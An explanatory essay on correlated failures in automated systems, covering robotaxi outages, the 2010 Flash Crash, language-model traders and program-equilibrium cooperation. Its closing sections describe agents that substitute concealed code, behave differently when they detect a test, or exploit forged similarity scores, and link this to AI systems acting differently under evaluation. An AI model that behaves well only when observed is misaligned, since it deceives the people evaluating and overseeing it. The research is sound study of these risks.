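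China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The pause kept every company from enlarging its fleet or entering a new city, including Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide, whose services were running normally. In July, Bloomberg reported in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) that China had gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review. By August, Apollo Go had returned to a few outer districts of Wuhan.

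San Francisco's cars could reach the assistants but had to wait for them, so more assistants would have helped. If the lost connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, adding assistants would not have helped there because the cars could not reach them.

### When stopping is not safe

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a self-driving car enters when it cannot continue its trip. Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard that excludes cars that pause in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

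A single car that stops in its lane is usually only a nuisance, because other drivers go around it or take another street, and an assistant soon gets it moving. These remedies fail when many cars stop at once. Suppose an ambulance can choose between two routes of ten blocks each, and a stalled car anywhere on a route closes it. If 1% of blocks have a stalled car, the chance that both routes are closed is (1 − 0.99¹⁰)², or about 0.9%. If 10% of blocks have one, the chance is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)², or about 42%. Ten times as many stalled cars therefore make it about 46 times as likely that both routes are closed. A stock exchange can use a trading halt as a shared fallback because orders can wait, whereas robotaxis that all stop can delay an ambulance.

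An emergency can also stop a fleet when emergency vehicles most need clear roads. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, emergency operators received about 40% more calls than average, and the fire department received 58% more. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals, damage mobile networks and send far more ambulances and fire engines onto the streets.

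Cars would do better to get out of the way before they stop. Zhu told Wang that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway once its emergency call system responded, so it could evidently still drive. A draft national standard that Chinese officials completed in June 2026 would require cars to manage by themselves when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. Pulling over may be hard on an elevated road without a shoulder, but city streets often have more room. At six metres each, all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage area would have needed about five kilometres of kerb, spread over nearly a third of the city.

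### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests to remote assistance. The company can now tell its cars when a whole region has lost power. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, a system for triaging problems, and more training for its emergency hotline staff.

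Cutting requests is a better solution than hiring enough assistants for the worst day. In the invented example, Waymo would need 150 assistants to keep up with 300 requests a minute, and half of them would be idle on an ordinary evening. If a third of the cars sent no request, 100 assistants would be enough to prevent a backlog.

But the remedy depends on a message reaching the cars, so it would not help if the connection failed. It also deals only with dark traffic signals, and later stoppages had other causes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked for statewide rules on robotaxis during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo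 meltdown*). On 18 November, several cars caused traffic jams when they could not get through streets flooded by a storm, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require companies to write emergency plans that scale with fleet size and test them in exercises with the city. These exercises don't require anyone to predict what will cause the next stoppage. An exercise in which 300 cars stop for no stated reason would still test the hotline, the retrieval crews and the decision to suspend service.

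### One flaw in nearly 3,900 cars

San Francisco's cars failed mainly through a shared service, but Waymo's June 2026 recall concerned another of the three routes to correlated failure, a shared design. The company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software fault had let cars drive into closed work zones on highways. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo restricted its cars' use of freeways while it worked on a fix.

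Waymo's 3,900 cars had thirteen incidents in two months, or roughly one for every 18,000 days that a car spends in service. A cautious rollout protects a fleet mainly from frequent faults, and one this rare is hard to find in advance. If Waymo had first tried the faulty software on 1% of the fleet, or 39 cars, it would have waited about 15 months on average to see one incident. This estimate is rough, since not every car uses freeways every day and simulations might have exposed the fault sooner.

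Shared software also has a great advantage, because one update can repair every car. Airlines in Europe had until December 2015 to fix the flaw in their collision avoidance software that the 2002 Überlingen collision had exposed. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can send out a repair as soon as it has one. Every car then benefits from an incident that happened to only one of them, whereas a human driver who learns to watch for closed lanes doesn't pass that lesson on to other drivers.

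However, a company has to find the right repair before distributing it. The fleet had seven incidents in San Francisco a month after the six in Phoenix. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had ordered the cars off the state's freeways after new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Either the cars involved had a repair that did not work well enough, or they had returned to freeways without one. Either way, the fleet still had the hazard five months after the recall.

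### Are the fleets safer overall?

At the March hearing, Michael Magee, Waymo's government relations director for California, said that the company's cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as harm from an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. Maxwell (2026) reported in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation found robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency responses.

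Even so, if the 88% reduction in serious crashes is about right, a shared failure would have to do enormous harm to outweigh it. If human drivers would have 100 serious crashes a year over the distance a fleet covers, and the fleet has 12, it prevents 88 a year. A failure of the whole fleet once every ten years would then have to do as much harm as 880 serious crashes to cancel the benefit. The known harm from the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan is far smaller.

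The crash record is much weaker evidence about disasters that have not happened yet. If a catastrophic failure has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that three years of driving will pass without one, and the record will look as good as if the danger did not exist. The risk could also grow faster than the benefit as fleets expand. A fleet ten times as large would prevent about ten times as many crashes, but if ten times as many cars stalled in an earthquake, the chance that an ambulance would find both its routes closed could rise much more than tenfold.

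## The Flash Crash of 2010 and trading programs since

Trading programs can fail together even when they belong to rival firms, because they all respond to the same prices. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis, by contrast, belonged to one company and relied on the same remote assistants. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of its losses in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall, which became known as the Flash Crash.

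Prices usually coordinate buyers and sellers well, without anyone having to exchange messages or agree on a plan. When a large investor sells, the price dips and others buy because the shares have become cheaper. But a lower price does not show why somebody is selling. A program that treats the dip as a warning will sell too, or stop buying, and the price will fall further.

### How one sale became a crash

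The official account is a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They released it on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The joint report focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall.

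At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with prices already volatile and buyers becoming scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Later accounts identify the company as Waddell & Reed. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. Such a rule is meant to keep a sale small relative to the market, but high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little for long. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume,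 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

A simple model shows when this feedback gets out of hand. Let V be the number of contracts that change hands in a minute, and B the part that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading, counting the original sale and every resale. Then

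V this minute = B + 0.09m × V in the previous minute

If m = 5, volume settles at B/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times B. If m is more than 1/0.09 (about 11), volume and selling both grow every minute. A program that sold a fixed number of contracts a minute would not create this loop. The falling price also affected volume, so the model does not estimate what happened. By 2:45 the actual program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute.

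Arbitrageurs profit when the same thing has different prices in two places, and their trading usually keeps the futures market in Chicago in line with the stock market. On 6 May they bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, so the selling pressure spread from futures to stocks.

By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders for the E-mini covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, sales of 1,100 contracts had just lowered the index by 12.75 points in about half a second. Those sales, worth less than $60 million, reduced the value of the 500 companies by about 1.2%.

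### The five-second pause

At that moment, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's computer calculates that stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it pauses trading until an auction sets a new price. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause.

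Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price soon began to rise. By 3:08, the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop. CME Group (2010) credited the recovery to the pause, which it said had given traders time to supply the missing buy orders.

This explanation makes sense if the missing buyers faced a coordination problem. A firm that keeps buying after the others have stopped may only be able to resell at a loss. If many firms return at once, buying is much safer for each of them. An auction collects all their orders before any trade happens, so no firm has to buy first.

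But *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), which examined every order in the E-mini to the millisecond, also found a fault in the published record of SPY trades. Starting at about the time the crash began, some trades appeared later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, these trades began to be marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may therefore have withdrawn because they could not trust their data, and returned when they could tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays may have been only a symptom of rapid trading. The pause may also have been necessary for the record to be corrected.

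The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Some trading firms had posted token offers to buy at a penny, which they never expected anyone to accept, and these were the only offers left when the real buyers withdrew. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders behind these trades came from ordinary customers. The exchanges later cancelled the trades.

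### How much did the sell program matter?

For another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records showing which account made each E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the program was selling 75,000. Trading among these firms could not have absorbed the sale. Longer-term investors had to buy, and they apparently did so only after a large drop in price.

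During the crash, high-frequency traders' programs responded to price movements as they had on the previous three days, while slower market makers changed their behaviour. The high-frequency programs did not malfunction in any obvious way, and a test of any one of them on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

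Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets in a third paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares had begun to differ between exchanges before the crash. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Once arbitrage stopped connecting the markets, the large seller could reach only the buyers in its own market. At one point, sellers were asking over 1% less for the E-mini than buyers were offering for SPY. The large seller sold most of its contracts after this breakdown, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. Yueshen calls the seller a victim and says the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

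Nanex, a market data company, challenged the official account more directly. It argued that the program only posted offers to sell and waited for someone to accept them, and never sold immediately at prices buyers were already offering. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's data, found that half of its orders were for immediate sale.

Aldrich and colleagues agree with the regulators that the large sale and the unsettled market together are enough to explain the crash, and they built a simulation in which such a sale produces one. They also compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path during the same hour that afternoon but did not suddenly plunge. This single comparison suggests that a nervous market and heavy message traffic were not enough by themselves to cause the crash. The sale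 probably mattered, but it would have done much less damage if more buyers had been present and the markets had stayed connected.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

In April 2015, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. For years he had practised spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. The exchange publishes the orders waiting at the ten nearest prices on each side of the market, and trading programs can use them to estimate supply and demand. Large sell orders suggest that the price is about to fall.

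The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes Sarao's methods. One program typically placed five sell orders at successive prices, all slightly above the best sell price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, usually within half a second, so buyers rarely reached them. A second program added one contract to an order whenever another trader joined the queue at the same price, which sent Sarao's order to the back. Sarao could sell contracts, use false orders to push the price down, then buy the contracts back for less. These and other methods brought in at least $12.8 million over about five years.

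On the day of the crash, the first program was active for more than four hours and 25 minutes, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). It modified its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts changed hands. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the exchange's books. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

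In a settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day. The regulators' original investigation could have found this. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said in Treasury & Risk's *Trading abuses go unpunished* (2015) that investigators had every order but did not look for spoofing.

There are good reasons to doubt that the false orders caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between sell orders this far from the current price and later price movements. The orders were gone before the steepest fall, so they could have contributed only by driving buyers away beforehand. They were also small compared with the $1.9 billion of E-minis that the large program had actually sold by 2:45. Still, Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have been tracking distant orders, and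 nobody outside the firms that ran them can check. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, neither of which required proof that he had caused the crash. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly in return for help catching other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Digital signatures would not have exposed Sarao, just as they would not expose a car that misreports its passengers. His orders were genuine, and a buyer who reached one could have traded. He did not intend them to be filled, but honest traders also cancel orders all the time. The evidence had to come from a pattern across thousands of orders, long after other programs had responded to them.

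### A false report from a real account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took control of the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The message went out at 1:07:50 p.m. to nearly two million followers. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion and the Dow fell 143.5 points, about 1%, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Associated Press (2013) issued a denial at 1:12, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

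The speed of the fall led many people to blame programs that scan the news for words such as "explosion". *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) gives this explanation. Eric Hunsader of Nanex disagreed in Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013), having found that high-frequency firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond to new data within milliseconds. People probably made the first trades, and programs that follow the market then joined the selling.

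Hunsader's timing is the better evidence, though it comes from one analyst. If it is right, most of the programs that spread the selling never processed the tweet. A firm could have checked every news report correctly and still sold, because its program was responding to real trades by people who had believed the tweet. Simulated cars spread an error in the same way when they reacted to a false message and then sent accurate broadcasts. The market damage was brief because the tweet's claim was easy to disprove and enough investors were ready to buy once they knew it was false.

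### When many markets halt at once

After the Flash Crash, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. Under rules the SEC approved in 2012, exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If trading cannot continue inside the band, the exchanges halt it for five minutes. Such a band would have kept Accenture's shares from trading at one cent.

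The system faced a severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after markets fell at home and abroad. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each. Most such products are funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a share.

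Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper than those shares, traders buy the fund and sell the shares. But other safeguards against a sell-off delayed the start of trading at the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that these funds held.

Suppose a fund holds two groups of shares, each worth $50 the night before. The first group opens 10% lower, at $45, and the second has not opened. The fund is worth $90 if the second group also falls 10%, but $80 if it falls 30%. A trader who sees the fund selling for $85 cannot tell whether it is cheap or expensive, and cannot sell the second group of shares to lock in a profit. With fewer traders willing to buy, the fund's price can fall to the edge of its own price band, and the exchange then halts the fund as well.

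According to Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*, Mary Jo White, then head of the SEC, said that some funds appeared to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Missing prices do not explain everything, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every share listed on Nasdaq opened on schedule. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

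Most orders can wait until a halt ends, but traders use the price of one security to value another, so each halt also removes information from markets that are still open. Traders can usually work around one missing price, but hundreds of simultaneous halts can leave them unable to value a fund reliably. After the 2010 crash, CME Group asked regulators for uniform price limits across shares and the futures based on them. August 2015 showed that the timing of halts and openings also has to match across securities whose prices depend on one another.

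### Traders built on language models

Traders that use language models can read the same commentary as well as the same prices, and they may interpret it alike because developers trained the models on similar text. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested how this could affect a simulated market.

They divide each agent's order into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between a share's price and its true value. If the share is worth $120 and costs $100, this part is an order to buy. The rest of the order reflects everything else, such as recent trends, the agent's remaining cash or the tone of the news. Let σ² be the variance of this second part and ρ its average correlation between agents. When N agents trade, the average of their second parts has

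variance = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the same formula as for the 1,000 machines with a shared service, applied to orders instead of failures. Adding agents shrinks only the first term, so the total can't fall below the second.

Ross and colleagues estimated the floor by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. A single model had a variance of about 0.021, and the floor was about 0.010. By the formula, 100 such agents would have a variance of 0.0101, about half that of a single model, while 100 independent agents would have a variance of 0.0002.

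Pairs of more capable models were also more strongly correlated, though Ross and colleagues measured capability with general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, which suggests that mixing suppliers may not reduce the correlation much. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations.

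Ross and colleagues describe the effect of model capability on market risk as non-monotone, meaning that improving the models could reduce risk up to a point and increase it beyond that, or the reverse. Better models might behave more alike, which raises ρ, but also make smaller errors, which lowers σ². The floor is the product of the two. The experiment shows how correlation changes with capability, but not how the floor changes.

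That gap matters because correlation can rise without any increase in risk. Suppose agents' shared errors have a variance of 0.010 and each agent's own random errors have a variance of 0.011. The correlation is 0.010/0.021, or 0.48. If better models cut the variance of the random errors to 0.002, the correlation rises to 0.010/0.012, or 0.83. But the shared variance, which sets the floor on risk, is still 0.010, and the market is slightly safer. To show that better models create more risk, Ross and colleagues would need to find that the shared errors grow.

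### Accurate and false information

In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues put agents that all ran the same language model in a market with "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The true value of the market's only stock started at $100, rose to $120 after about a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after two thirds. In each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between buying and selling. With all three models they tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the noise traders. Acting alike helped here because the agents were right about the direction.

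The third experiment kept the same market but added eight comments per round that all the agents could read. In one version, the comments were mixed and generic. In the other, every comment claimed that the agents' estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value rose to $120, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at about $90 and sell at $100, when it should have bought.

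| Model | Score on a general knowledge test | Average pricing error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | $2.10 | 42% |

Ross and colleagues call the Google model Gemini 2.0 Flash, without "Lite", when describing the third experiment. The pricing errors are for markets with no noise traders. With mixed comments, all the orders were in the right direction. With false comments, the average pricing error in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders.

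In the table, the models with higher test scores did worse in both experiments, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Ross and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the second experiment, based on order size. For a given gap between price and value, Gemini placed the largest orders and Sonnet the smallest. A cautious trader that places small orders corrects prices more slowly, even if it understands them well.

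The third experiment's result was nearly built into its design. Every agent received the same false comments in every round, was told to act on them, and had no way to check them. The market also had no investors who did their own research and could profit by buying when the agents sold. In 2013, such buyers helped to end the fall within minutes. Ross and colleagues ran each version of the experiment only three times, with a single share whose true value did not depend on trading. They did not test whether the floor stays in place in a working market as more agents are added. The five-to-sevenfold increase therefore shows what could go wrong, but it is not a forecast for real markets, where false reports rarely reach everyone and go unanswered for long.

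Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, raised similar concerns in a December 2025 report cited by Ross and colleagues. They were concerned that institutions using similar models could behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs.

Nobody has publicly traced a market crash to language-model traders. The events of 2010, 2013 and 2015, and the sharp swings in US government bonds in October 2014 and in the pound in October 2016, all came years before such models could trade. But the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because US authorities took nearly five years to accuse Sarao even though investigators had every order from the start. Trading records can also show which account placed an order without showing which model chose it, so a crash caused by similar models might look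 like many firms independently deciding to sell. Ross and colleagues therefore want supervisors to test how alike the models trade before anything goes wrong, much as they already check whether many banks are exposed to the same loss.

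## Programs that read each other before they choose

Agents in a prisoner's dilemma learn nothing from each other's promises to cooperate. Traders had a similar problem in 2010, when they could see Navinder Sarao's sell orders but not the program that would cancel them. Programs have an advantage over people in this dilemma because one can read another's code before choosing. This ability provides the strongest theoretical case that machines can escape a social dilemma without anyone to punish defectors.

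### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing directly between cooperating and defecting. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as a file. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Unlike in the ordinary dilemma, a player who switches also changes the other player's choice, so neither has to leave a deposit.

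The program is fragile because it compares text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would do the same. So would rewriting the same rule as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". If ten versions were equally common and programs met at random, one meeting in ten would end in cooperation, and the average payoff would be 1.2 instead of 3.

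### Looking for a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a program that bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. No other program can exploit it as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false.

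The behavior of two such programs is harder to predict when they meet, because each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. The outcome follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let A mean "the first program cooperates" and B mean "the second program cooperates".

1. If A is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
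2. If B is provable, the first program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but Critch showed that the result still holds if that limit is high enough.

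The choice a program makes when its proof search fails affects the outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since nobody can exploit the program that defects by default, it must be the one that defects. The more trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

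The original program cooperates even with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant that also requires proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The larger difficulty is the proof search, which Duclaux and colleagues call computationally impractical. Proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

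### Simulating the other program

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same.

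When two of these programs meet, each simulation either ends at once in cooperation, with probability ε, or starts another simulation. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate. The chance that the chain lasts more than n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, and its average length is

1 × ε + 2 × (1 − ε)ε + 3 × (1 − ε)²ε + … = 1/ε

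If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten steps on average and lasts more than 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

Against a program that always defects, the ε program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector's average payoff is

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is less than 3, the payoff from cooperating, whenever ε is below 0.5.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose ε is 0.4 and the other program cooperates at random with probability 5/6. The ε program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9, and the other program earns about 3.02, slightly more than it would by always cooperating. With these payoffs, ε must be no more than 1/3 to make occasional defection unprofitable too. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more computation.

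| ε | Average number of steps | Payoff to a constant defector | Payoff to the ε program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The ε program only needs to run the other program, not analyze it. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the ε program also cooperates with the proof-based programs, though the more demanding variant requires a small restriction on ε. Two companies could therefore use different methods and still cooperate. The exact-copy program, by contrast, defects against both kinds.

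The method becomes much harder to use with more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if a program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average. When ε is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations, and the process might never end.

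### Cooperation based on measured similarity

Programs may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see only a number that measures how different the two agents are. Each agent cooperates if its number is no higher than a threshold its owner chose. In their example, each agent's number is the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random error between 0 and 1. Cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1.

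If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, and that agent defects whenever its error exceeds 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. These defections raise its average payoff by 0.2. But the other agent now defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first agent's average payoff by 0.3, so lowering the threshold leaves the owner worse off.

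This depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same change would raise the first agent's average payoff from 3 to 3.08, so the measure of difference has to suit the game. Learning to cooperate is also difficult. Neural networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect, while those first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

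Some language models respond to a similarity score without any special training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100% and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

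The score was fixed before these models chose, so defecting could not lower it. In the situation that Oesterheld and colleagues analysed, by contrast, an owner who lowers a threshold also changes the measured difference. With a fixed score, cooperation makes sense only if a model treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should.

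The source of the score also had little effect on the models' choices. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can forge a score could exploit agents like these by claiming to be similar and then defecting.

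### Can the reader understand the code?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. The models had to say whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

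An error rate of 12% would be tolerable if the errors were random. If a reader cooperated with every program it judged to be cooperative, a constant defector would earn 1 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.48 against it, while a constant cooperator would earn 3 × 0.88 = 2.64. But an opponent can search for a defecting program that the reader misjudges, and then earn 5 every time. Average accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore a poor guide to safety against a hostile one. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

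Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Feints, or programs designed mainly to mislead, were common only among copies that the researchers had told to deceive. Those copies did not score much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied more on how earlier rounds had gone. Agents that meet repeatedly may find each other's past behavior easier to use than each other's code.

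### Is the code on display the code that runs?

Reading another player's program helps only if that player runs the program you read. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can substitute programs that look the same but behave differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game (leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A player who secretly replaces a cooperative program with a defecting one gets 5 instead of 3, because the other program cannot detect the switch and still cooperates.

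Testing a program does not solve this problem if the program can recognise a test. An opponent that cooperated in simulations and defected in the real game would always earn 5 against the ε program. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the concern that AI systems may behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

Tennenholtz avoided the problem by assuming that a shared computer runs both programs. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies smart contracts as a real setting close to this. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain such as Ethereum, and they can inspect one another. Many computers run the same public code and check the result, so one owner cannot secretly substitute another program.

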